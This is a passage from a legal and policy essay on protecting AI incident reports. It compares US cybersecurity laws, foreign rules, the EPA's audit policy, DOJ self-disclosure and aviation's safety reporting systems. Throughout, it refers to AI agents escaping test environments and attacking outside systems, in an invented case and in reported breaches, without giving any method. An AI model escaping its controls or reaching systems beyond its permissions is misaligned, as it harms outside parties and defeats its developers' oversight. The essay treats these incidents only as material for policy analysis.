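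Regulators may not use indicators given to the federal government to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement action. But a regulator who thinks that testing with a muted alarm broke the law could argue that this restriction doesn't apply. The government may also use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the main federal anti-hacking law. Congress presumably had outside hackers in mind, but the intruder an AI developer describes is its own agent. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, which should protect a developer whose agent escaped by accident.

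The law protects sharing with rivals fairly well. The U.S. Code exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators and defensive measures or help each other investigate or prevent a threat. The exemption does not cover prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, such as the date of a product launch, so a company should leave these out of its reports. Because the law creates no duty to act on a warning, other developers can accept reports more safely, but they can also ignore them.

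An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have preserved some claims against companies for gross negligence or wilful misconduct in the activities it authorised. The protection Congress enacted has no such exception. The omission matters less than it might because the protection covers the sharing of information, not the conduct that led to the incident.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should still update them, for instance to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That would make it easier to report attacks on AI systems, but it would not help much with reporting what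 a developer's own agent did to somebody else.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave CISA 2015 a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. The law lapsed until 12 November, when Congress renewed it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for several days before a spending law extended it on 3 February to 30 September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Another spending law, approved on 2 September, extended it to 11 December (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears*, 2026).

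On 8 December 2026, three days before the law was due to expire again, House lawmakers introduced a stopgap bill that would fund the government to 19 March 2027 and extend the law once more (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*).

Companies may still share information during a lapse, but Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse* (2025) warns that they do so without the law's protections. Under the U.S. Code, the protections continue for anything a company shared before the expiry date. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* (Brown, 2026) reports that Congress also made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 was therefore protected in the end, but could not be sure of that until four months later.

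Short renewals would be a bigger problem for detailed reports than for indicators. A company can share a malicious web address within minutes of finding it, while it knows the law is in force. An investigation into an AI agent's behaviour may take months, and no renewal so far has lasted eight months. A company could therefore begin an investigation while the law is in force and finish it with no protection, and its lawyers would be right to plan for that.

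Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, refused to support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute therefore has little to do with whether the protections are too generous. Most other lawmakers involved wanted to keep the law, and a House committee voted unanimously for a version lasting to 2035. In November, Starks (2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*) described a campaign to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. The White House has also pressed regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Paul is due to leave the chair in 2027, so a long renewal may become easier.

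Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. Legal protection may matter less than its supporters believe, or companies with long-standing arrangements may have expected Congress to restore the protection, as it did. Daniel mostly sees companies that had already decided to share, so his experience is weak evidence about those that need persuading.

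### CIRCIA and the investigation behind the report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes much closer to protecting a detailed report. It will require organisations in critical sectors to tell the agency CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24.

Its protections, set out in the U.S. Code, cover all three kinds of loss in the earlier calculation. Claimants may not obtain a report through discovery or use it in any federal or state court. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely from it. Public-records laws do not apply to it, and the agency must remove the victim's identity before sharing the information with infrastructure operators or the public. If these clauses worked perfectly, they would reduce the invented company's loss from reporting from 33 to about 12, the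 same as if it stayed silent.

But the exclusion from court covers only the report and records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it. Suppose the engineers write an investigation memo to help them repair the test environment, and a lawyer condenses it into a report for the agency. The university can obtain the memo, though not the report, so the company's expected damages return to 15 and its total cost rises to 21. Capital One would probably have had the same problem with its Mandiant report.

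Congress drew this line for a good reason: without it, a company could hide old emails by attaching them to a report. But the line still gives lawyers a reason to keep the fullest account from the company's engineers. A company that follows the advice Schwarcz and colleagues heard from breach lawyers could send the government a frank report but brief its own staff only by telephone, so the government would learn more than it does now but the company might learn less.

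The bar on regulatory use also has an exception for regulators that expressly let companies meet their reporting rules by filing with the agency CISA. This is sensible, because a company should not be able to satisfy a regulator's demand for information and then forbid the regulator to use it. But Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* explains that companies also want agencies to align their overlapping reporting rules. If regulators respond by accepting a single shared report, companies will have fewer forms to fill in, but what they write will be less protected.

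CIRCIA gives a company less protection if it withholds information until it is subpoenaed. If the agency suspects a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, and under the U.S. Code the company's answer gets the same protection as a report. If the answer is inadequate or the company doesn't respond, the agency can issue a subpoena, and it may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. This is a rough version of Kaplow and Shavell's idea that the discount for reporting should be larger when the government knows less.

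None of these duties applies to private companies yet. The agency proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. The government had not released the text, so outsiders could not tell how far it differed from the proposal.

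CIRCIA also requires reports from organisations that experience an incident. In the invented case, that is mainly the university. The AI company may have experienced one too, because its agent defeated the company's controls. But the law is much better suited to a hospital reporting a ransomware attack than to a developer reporting that its agent attacked a hospital.

An older federal programme for critical infrastructure information uses wording that would suit a detailed report better. Its definition in the U.S. Code includes past assessments of a system's weaknesses and any past "operational problem or solution" connected with an attack or failure, which might cover even the manager's delay. The law also bars claimants from using information directly in a civil lawsuit without the consent of the company that submitted it in good faith. But the wording applies only to critical infrastructure,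 which probably excludes an AI developer's test environment.

### Australia, the European Union and Germany

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 restricts the use of the report that a business must make within 72 hours of paying a ransom, and of information that a company voluntarily gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major attacks. Agencies may use this information to help contain the incident, but not to investigate or punish the company for a civil breach of the law. With narrow exceptions, courts may not admit it as evidence against the company, whether in a negligence claim or in a case seeking a fine.

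The Australian rule, which is already in force, protects a report in roughly the way CIRCIA does. It has the same weakness, because a regulator can use its own powers to demand the facts from the company, and a claimant can ask for the company's internal investigation. A company in Medibank's position would therefore still have to argue over privilege.

This rule probably would not have protected OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia rather than the Coordinator, and the voluntary scheme is for organisations affected by an incident and those acting for them. Services Australia was the affected organisation. The American laws have the same mismatch, because they were written for companies describing what somebody else had done to them.

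The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of important services, requires more reporting but offers less protection. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. The final report must describe the incident in detail and give its likely root cause and the measures taken. In return, the article provides that the mere act of notifying must not increase an organisation's liability.

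On a natural reading, this protects the invented company only from the argument that filing a report made its position worse. It does not stop the university from using the report's contents, or a regulator from opening an investigation because of them. National law may add more protection, but the directive does not require it. On the earlier figures, the company's cost of reporting would stay at 33. The EU relies instead on the duty to report, backed by fines that can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important organisations.

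Germany's Federal Data Protection Act gives unusually strong protection to one kind of report, the notification of a personal data breach. EU law requires companies to send these notifications to the authorities, and sometimes to the people affected. German authorities may use a notification in proceedings to fine the company that sent it only if the company consents, and a parallel rule covers criminal proceedings. The reasoning is that the state should not compel people to report a breach and then use the report to punish them.

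The German rule protects the notification but leaves the breach punishable, so an authority that learns of the breach from a customer's complaint can still impose a fine. Lawyers disagree about whether the authority may use the notification as a lead, and about whether EU law allows Germany to have the rule. If authorities could not follow leads from a notification, the rule would come close to protecting the facts. A company that expected an investigation would then have a reason to report everything before the investigation began.

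The rule does not affect private claims. For the invented company, it would cut the expected fine from 10 to perhaps 2 but leave the damages and lost business unchanged. Reporting would cost 25, about twice as much as silence, so Germany still needs the duty and its penalties to get reports.

| Law | Use of the report in a private lawsuit | Use of the report to impose a fine | Release to the public |
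|---|---|---|---|
| CISA 2015 | No bar, except on suits over the sharing itself | Barred for lawful activities | Exempt from public-records laws |
| CIRCIA | Barred | Barred, unless the regulator accepts the report in place of its own | Exempt, with the victim's name removed before wider sharing |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Barred for civil penalties | Limited to permitted purposes |
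| NIS2, Article 23 | No bar on using the contents | No bar on using the contents | Authorities may inform the public when necessary |
| German data protection law | No bar | Only with the company's consent | The company must tell affected people if the risk to them is high |

The third premise is therefore partly right. CIRCIA and the Australian law show that legislatures can remove most of the legal exposure that a report creates. But they have not removed the exposure that comes from the investigation a company needs to write a detailed report.

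### Whether injured people lose their evidence

When a law excludes a report from court, people like the university's researchers may lose the best evidence of why they were harmed. They lose little if the company would never have written the report without that protection, but more under a law such as CIRCIA, which requires the report anyway. In that case, they give up evidence in the hope that the protected report will be franker and prevent injuries to other people.

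Supporters of protection reply that the facts stay open to discovery. CIRCIA explicitly preserves access to every record that the company did not create solely for its report, so the university loses only the company's summary of the evidence.

Critics can answer that this works better for a burst pipe than for an AI agent. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own transcripts, missed one hacking incident at first. A judge would probably think it disproportionate to make a company hand over hundreds of millions of transcripts, and few claimants could read them. Even with the right logs, it may be unclear why a model acted as it did.

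The Hugging Face breach is a good test of both arguments. Suppose OpenAI had made its short public statement in July but sent the late-August technical report only to a government agency, under a law like CIRCIA. Someone who lost money because of the breach then sues OpenAI for negligence. The claimant has to prove that OpenAI's models were responsible, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss.

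The claimant could prove OpenAI's responsibility from its public statement and Hugging Face's own evidence. Without that statement, the claimant might have known only that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, not whom to sue. This is another reason to require a prompt public notice alongside the protected report.

Proving carelessness would take more work, but probably not much knowledge of AI. The most damaging events in OpenAI's report, such as the alert of 27 June and the advice that the test did not have to stop, would normally leave messages and records of who approved what. A competent lawyer would ask for all earlier warnings about the test and question the staff on call. The lawyer would not need to understand the model's reasoning to follow a message saying that the run could continue. The reply about discovery therefore holds up well here, provided the company wrote such things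 down and kept them.

The critics have the better argument on causation. OpenAI might say that the agents would have got out even if staff had acted on the June alert. To answer that, the claimant would need to know how the agents found their routes and whether a particular safeguard would have blocked them. Even OpenAI's leaders did not fully understand at the time what the agents were doing, and an outside expert with selected logs, and perhaps no access to the model, would find it much harder to work this out.

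Without the report, this lawsuit would be slower and more expensive, and the claimant might lose on causation. A company of Hugging Face's size could probably manage without it. But someone whose welfare payment stopped because an agent had altered a record might have no logs and no money for experts, and might not suspect that an AI system was involved. The objection about redress is strongest for people in that position.

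As a compromise, a law could protect the analysis and leave the facts available in a usable form. Under American air accident law, for example, claimants may use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board investigators, but not the Board's report on the probable cause of a crash. An AI law could likewise require a dated timeline and an index to the relevant logs, both open to claimants, and protect only the company's conclusions and recommendations. But any honest timeline would include the alert of 27 June. Companies would still fear the entries that matter most to claimants, and might make them as vague as they could.

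A law could also make the case easier to prove without the report. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to software, including AI. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the university could not use it, but a legislature could write a similar rule for other claimants.

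This would protect injured people better than a timeline would, but it would also make reporting more expensive. If such a rule let the university expect the same $15 million in damages with or without the company's report, a protected report would cost the company $21 million rather than $12 million. Silence costs $16 million with the $20 million penalty for hiding an incident, so the company would go back to saying nothing. The legislature would have to raise that penalty above $45 million to make reporting cheaper again.

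## Good faith, negligence and concealment

Any law that makes incident reporting less risky for companies has to define which companies it protects. Few people would object to protecting a company that made an honest mistake, or want to protect one that lied. It is harder to decide whether to protect a company that was careless and then told the truth about it.

Staff at the invented AI company muted an alarm, and a manager put off a repair after an engineer's warning. If the company promptly reports both facts to the government, it has reported in good faith, however badly it behaved before. Another developer might carefully test its agent in a well-built environment, suffer a failure that no expert would have predicted, and then delete the logs. Other companies can learn only from the careless company, so a safe harbor for reporting should cover that company and exclude the developer that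 deleted its logs.

Protecting an incident report does not excuse the carelessness it describes, but reducing the fine or damages partly does. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to consider how bad the conduct was when a law includes such a reduction.

### Why excluding negligence leaves little to protect

A safe harbor that excluded reports from negligent companies would protect the companies that need it least. A detailed report is dangerous to a company mainly because it helps someone prove negligence, and a company that took every reasonable precaution has much less to fear from its own report.

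Most incidents also involve some negligence, at least in hindsight. American courts often ask whether the burden of taking a precaution was smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Fixing the muted alarm might have taken an engineer one afternoon, which looks obviously worthwhile once a laboratory has lost two years of measurements. Most investigations will find a similarly easy precaution that was missed.

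The company also has to decide whether to report before it knows how a court will judge its conduct. In the earlier calculation, a protected report cost it $12 million, an unprotected one $33 million, and silence $16 million once the law penalised hiding. If p is the chance that the company loses the protection after reporting, a report costs 12 + 21p million dollars on average, which is less than silence only if p is below about 19%. A company whose manager overruled an engineer would surely put its chance of being found negligent higher than that, so it would stay silent.

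Many laws therefore exclude only gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. This is much better, but it leaves some doubt, because one lawyer could describe the manager's decision as a poor choice of priorities and another as conscious disregard of a known danger. A law that grants immunity needs one of these exclusions, but a law that protects only the report can probably do without both, because claimants and regulators can still use other evidence to punish the conduct.

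### The nine conditions of the EPA's audit policy

Because a state of mind is difficult to prove, regulators have mostly replaced good faith with a list of acts they can check. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used such a list since 1995 for companies that find and disclose their own violations of environmental law. The current version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), has nine conditions.

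The EPA's fines have two parts. One recovers the "economic benefit", which is what the company gained by breaking the law. The other, the "gravity" part, is punishment. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, and one that meets all but the first pays a quarter of it.

Suppose a factory saved $40,000 by installing a filter late and would normally face a gravity penalty of $200,000. If its regular audit found the problem, the factory would owe at most $40,000. If somebody noticed the problem by chance, the factory would owe up to $90,000. The EPA keeps the right to collect the gain so that companies can't profit from delay or undercut competitors that obeyed the law. According to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, the agency used this right in under 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures.

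The equivalent gain for the hypothetical AI company would be whatever it earned by launching its product before making the repair. The table shows how the company would fare if similar conditions applied to AI incidents.

| Condition | What the company must show | The AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An audit or compliance system found the violation | Passes if a regular review of logs found the intrusion |
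| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or settlement required the check that found it | Fails if the law required that review |
| Prompt disclosure | It wrote to the agency within 21 days of discovery | Late for the earlier attempts, which an engineer had noticed a month before |
| Independent discovery | It came forward before an inspection, complaint, lawsuit notice or whistleblower | Fails if the university complained first |
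| Correction | It fixed the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied the harm | Has closed the route, but still has to help the laboratory |
| Prevention | It agreed in writing to stop the violation from recurring | Passes with its new check before every test |
| No repetition | No similar violation at the site in three years, or as part of a pattern across sites in five | Passes, because no authority had cited it before |
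| Excluded violations | No serious actual harm, no imminent and substantial danger, and no breach of an order | Probably passes, unless lost research counts as serious harm |
| Cooperation | It gave the agency what it needed and did not hide or destroy evidence | Passes if it kept the logs |

The 21 days begin when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so a company can't delay the deadline by sending alerts to somebody who doesn't understand them. The company doesn't have to be certain or confess, because EPA (2021) lets it disclose that it "may have" broken the law. If an audit takes months, each violation has its own deadline. If a company finds a fault at one plant and runs the same equipment at others, EPA expects it to disclose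 the likely violations at those plants too. An AI developer whose test environments all relied on one update service would be in a similar position if it found a fault in one of them.

The condition on voluntary discovery concerns only how the company found the violation, so a company can get the discount even if the law required it to report what it found. If a safe harbor for AI incidents had the same condition, and a law required developers to monitor their agents' logs, anything they found that way would be ineligible. Stricter monitoring rules would then leave fewer incidents for the safe harbor to cover. A legislature could avoid this by rewarding companies that monitor well, whether or not the law requires them to.

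EPA has also rarely used the exclusion for serious harm. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and EPA applied the exclusion fewer than a dozen times. One case involved an evacuation and another the death of an employee. Lawmakers could reasonably deny a discount after a disaster, but they would still want the company's account of what caused it.

The main gap for incident reporting is that none of the nine conditions expressly requires a company to explain why a violation happened or who had warned about it, although the company must fully disclose the specific violation. An AI law would have to add those requirements to get detailed reports.

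The policy also gives companies no legal right to the discount. It is guidance for settlements, and the EPA may depart from it. The agency will generally not recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, but the Justice Department makes the final decision. Private claimants can still sue.

Several states went further and kept environmental audits out of discovery and out of court, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). EPA opposes such laws because audit reports may contain the cause of a violation and the extent of the harm, which injured people need to know. It therefore offers lower fines without keeping the reports secret, whereas CIRCIA protects the report but leaves the fine unchanged.

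### Whether self-reporters later complied better

The discount is easier to defend if companies that report themselves are also better at preventing violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. It also found that regulators had shifted enforcement resources away from these companies. Less scrutiny could make a company's compliance record look better even if its conduct hadn't changed, so the improvement in environmental performance is more reassuring.

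In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean past records, and none among those with more problematic histories. This supports the EPA's condition on repeat violations. It also suggests that regulators should not relax their inspections of a company with a poor record just because it has reported itself.

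These findings do not show that the discount caused the improvement, because managers who volunteer bad news might have fixed their plants without it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes related research by Short on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, which found that regulators got better results by watching companies than by warning them. So regulators seem to need to keep inspecting companies that promise to do better.

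It is also unclear how much the disclosures revealed. Winston & Strawn report that more than half of those made through the EPA's online system concerned a law on reporting hazardous chemicals, often because a company had failed to file a form. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* had already concluded that the typical disclosed violation was minor compared with those the agency found itself. Under an AI safe harbor, companies could likewise report many trivial errors and few serious intrusions.

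### Self-disclosure of crimes

The US Justice Department offers companies a larger reward for disclosing crimes. In March 2026 it adopted its first policy covering all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarises the terms. The department will not prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate victims. If a company cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify for this treatment, it will normally get an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range.

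According to a former official quoted in GIR's *DOJ adopts single self-disclosure policy, overrules other offices and units*, the single policy's text is essentially that of an earlier policy covering one division. Under that earlier policy, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a disclosure is voluntary only if the company had no existing duty to tell the department about the misconduct, the department did not already know about it, and discovery was not imminent. "Full cooperation" includes handing over all relevant non-privileged facts and identifying the source of each. Repair includes an analysis of root causes, so this policy comes closer than the EPA's to requiring a detailed report.

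Its deadline is much vaguer. A company must disclose within a "reasonably prompt" time and prove that it did. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* examined nine cases in which companies received credit for speed, and only two gave a measurable period. One company came forward within three months of identifying possible misconduct, and the other within two weeks of its board learning about it. A company that took 16 months to disclose a bribery scheme was too late, although JD Supra's *Better Late Than Never* notes that prosecutors gave weight to other things it had done. A company that takes four months can't tell from this record whether it will qualify.

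The Justice Department is more lenient than the EPA, whose policy disqualifies a company if a whistleblower has already reported to the government. Under the department's rule, a company whose whistleblower goes to both the company and the government still has 120 days from the internal report to self-report. National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026) confirms that this rule is still in place. The 120 days give staff less reason to fear that speaking up will ruin their employer's chance of leniency, but they also let the company wait to see whether anyone complains to the government.

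Most AI incidents are not crimes, so this policy matters here mainly as a model. The department expects a company to identify everyone involved in the misconduct and discipline those responsible. This makes sense for bribery but would be a bad model for incident investigations, because an engineer who had muted an alarm, for example, would have a strong reason to say nothing.

### Just culture in European aviation

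European law protects that engineer's counterpart in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours. It aims for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

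Employers may not penalise staff because of what they reported. Governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches of the law that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care plainly required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

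If an AI law used this test, the engineer who muted an alarm that kept going off for no reason would very probably be safe, since many colleagues would have done the same. The manager's case is less clear, because postponing a repair for a product launch was a worse decision, but the manager may not have understood that the agent could reach outside systems. The test leaves room for argument, but it sets the threshold far above ordinary carelessness.

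The test suits companies less well. A junior engineer can fairly say that nobody taught them what the alarm meant, but the company decided what to teach them, how many people to hire and when to launch. A sensible AI law could therefore give staff generous protection and the company less. It would still need to protect both, because the company's report depends on what its engineers are willing to tell it.

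### The Uber case

In 2016 the FTC was investigating the ride-hailing company Uber over a 2014 data breach. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, testified to the agency under oath on 4 November. Ten days later, hackers emailed him about a new breach. They had found an access key in Uber's private code and used it to copy data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

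Uber paid the two hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC, whose investigation was still open. When a new chief executive asked the following year what had happened, Sullivan edited a written summary to remove the fact that the hackers had taken data. Uber's new managers investigated, announced the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan.

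In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and actively hiding it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there had been no crime to hide. The appeals court rejected this and upheld the convictions in March 2025.

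Prosecutors charged Sullivan over what he did after the breach. Leaving an access key in code was careless, and a frank account of it would have been useful to other companies. Hiding the breach also did harm. Prosecutors said that the same hackers went on to break into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to extort money from its owner.

Uber itself avoided prosecution. In 2022 it admitted that its staff had failed to tell the FTC about the breach, and prosecutors gave its new managers credit for investigating and disclosing it. Those managers could blame their predecessors, so disclosure was much less risky for them than it would have been for Sullivan, who had just testified about the company's security. When a reporting law relies on disclosure by the people responsible for a failure, they will often have a similar reason to conceal it. One remedy is to let somebody else file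 the report, such as a board committee or a safety officer who does not answer to the head of security.

A safe harbor like the EPA's might not have changed Sullivan's decision. Uber was already under investigation, and the EPA generally denies its discount to a facility in that position. The EPA has good reasons for this policy, but the policy leaves a company with no reward for coming forward when it is most tempted to lie. A smaller discount for promptly correcting what it has told an investigator would help.

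The conviction should make executives less willing to sign false documents. It may also encourage some of them to avoid learning awkward facts, or to hand every decision to a lawyer. That would be an overreaction, since the jury had to find active concealment, and an honest mistake about whether to report would not have been enough. But the case alarmed many security chiefs, and a clear rule on what they must report, and to whom, would probably reassure them more than a promise of lenient prosecution.

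### Six hard cases

Real reports will often satisfy some conditions and fail others. Each of these cases changes something about the invented AI company.

Suppose a journalist calls on Monday to ask about the intrusion, and the company reports it on Tuesday. The Justice Department would deny credit because disclosure was imminent. The EPA's list is less clear, since it mentions complaints, lawsuits and regulators but not journalists. A report this late should not earn a reduced fine. But the journalist probably doesn't know about the muted alarm, and the company might still disclose it if the law protected the detailed report. The law could also allow the reduced fine if the company's dated drafts show that it was already preparing to report when the journalist called.

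Suppose the company reports within two days that the agent took no data, and the logs later show that it did. If good faith is judged by what the company knew at the time, this report qualifies, provided the company corrects it promptly. Anthropic's first count of its hacking incidents was also too low. If companies lose protection over honest errors, they will wait to report until they are certain. But a company misleads readers if it says it found no evidence of theft when nobody has looked, so an early report should state what staff have checked. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that people involved in an incident with an AI agent may have different accounts of it, so investigators should not assume that an inconsistency means someone lied.

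A report can also be accurate in every sentence and leave out the engineer's warning. This is harder to excuse because the company knows what it has omitted. The omission is easy to defend if the form requires only a description of what happened. The form should also require the company to state whether anyone had raised a concern about the same weakness in the past year, and a senior manager should sign that statement after a reasonable search. Leaving out a known warning would then make the statement false, and the company should lose its protection. The law should apply this test to the final report rather than the first notice, which may come before staff have finished investigating, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face breach.

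If the company reports the open update service and promises to close it, but an agent escapes through it again six months later, the EPA would deny a discount for the second incident if it had already granted one for the first. That seems right. The first incident is more difficult, because the company had left the defect unrepaired after an engineer's warning. The EPA counts only official notices and earlier discounts as repeat violations, so an internal warning would not disqualify the company. A legislature could count internal warnings too, but that would punish companies for recording them. Some AI faults may have no complete repair. The EPA accepts that a company can't always correct a violation, as long as it prevents a recurrence, and a developer could do this by restricting what the agent can reach.

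A company might receive alerts about outgoing traffic, tell staff not to open them, and report the intrusion only after discovering it by accident. The EPA's deadline would run from when a prudent person would have understood the alerts, so the report would be late. The EPA also reserves the right to recommend prosecution where senior managers were wilfully blind to violations. These rules are harder to apply to a company that had no alerts because it had no monitoring. The law could make a minimum level of monitoring, adjusted to the company's size, a condition of protection, and require companies to keep their logs for a minimum period. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short to notice an attack that builds up slowly.

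In the last case, the agent escaped because of a flaw in a supplier's software, and the company's report says so. Protection for the company should not extend to the supplier, which has reported nothing. But the supplier may threaten to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, or complain that the company is shifting the blame in a document the supplier can't see. The law could block lawsuits over statements made in good faith to the authority, and the authority could send the relevant part of the report to the supplier for a response. Under the EPA's rules, the supplier would probably be too late for a reduced penalty, because somebody else had already reported the flaw. Such a rule would encourage companies to report quickly, but could also stop them from investigating together. Giving the supplier a short period to file its own report would be a reasonable compromise.

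### Where reasonable designs differ

Lawmakers who agree on these conditions could still disagree about what happens when a company fails one. They could withdraw all protection, which is simple and gives companies a strong reason to comply, or only part of it for a minor failure, such as filing two days late. If a company would lose only half its protection, it would still report when its chance of failing was as high as about 38%, compared with 19% if it would lose all of it. Partial withdrawal therefore makes more sense for problems with deadlines and paperwork, and full withdrawal for lies and destroyed evidence.

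A fixed deadline is easier to plan for than a "reasonably prompt" one, but it will sometimes penalise an honest company that needed longer. The EPA sets a deadline and grants extensions to companies that ask in advance, which seems better than either alone.

The time a company waits to learn whether it has qualified also matters. The EPA now processes routine disclosures automatically and replies at once, which reduces the uncertainty. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) found that the agency could not ensure that it was effectively screening disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards. An authority receiving AI incident reports could quickly confirm that a report was on time and answered every question, but wait to judge whether it was true until somebody had checked the logs.

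## Whether protection has produced more reports and fewer accidents

The fourth premise of the case for safe harbors is that organisations will submit reports if the law protects them, and that other organisations will become safer by acting on those reports. A law can promise protection to the right companies and still achieve little if they do not trust the promise or if nobody acts on their reports. The United States has protected incident reports in aviation for fifty years, in medicine for twenty and in cybersecurity for ten, so there is a long record to test this premise against.

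More reports, better reports and fewer accidents are separate outcomes. A hospital might file twice as many reports of patient falls without learning why patients fall. Or it might find the cause but lack the staff to address it.

### Why a rise in reports is ambiguous

The number of reports is the easiest outcome to measure, but it depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them people notice, and what share of the noticed incidents they report. Suppose AI developers have 100 incidents in a year, notice 40 and report 20. The next year they file 40 reports. They may have started to report everything they notice, which is the purpose of a safe harbor. They may have improved their monitoring and noticed 80 incidents, while still reporting only half. Or they may have had 200 incidents and noticed and reported the same shares as before.

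People who run reporting systems tend to interpret changes in the number of reports favourably. When reports to NASA's aviation system were about to pass 100,000 for 2023, NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports from charter operators fell by 30% between January and June 2025, *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the charter aviation safety foundation ACSF, listed improved safety as one of several possible reasons, along with the end of winter weather and people reporting less. Because a rise and a fall can both be interpreted as good news, the number of reports alone isn't much use for judging safety.

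Telling these explanations apart requires a count of incidents that does not rely on the reports. Medicine has such a count. Aviation has one for accidents, which are hard to hide, but not for most near misses.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

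The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its own power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it to report something unsafe, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

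The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects reporters. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete any other details that could identify the people involved. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff eventually destroy the original report as well. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement, and says NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

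The strip is useful if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot can show that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This waiver of penalties does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, so the system is mainly for near misses.

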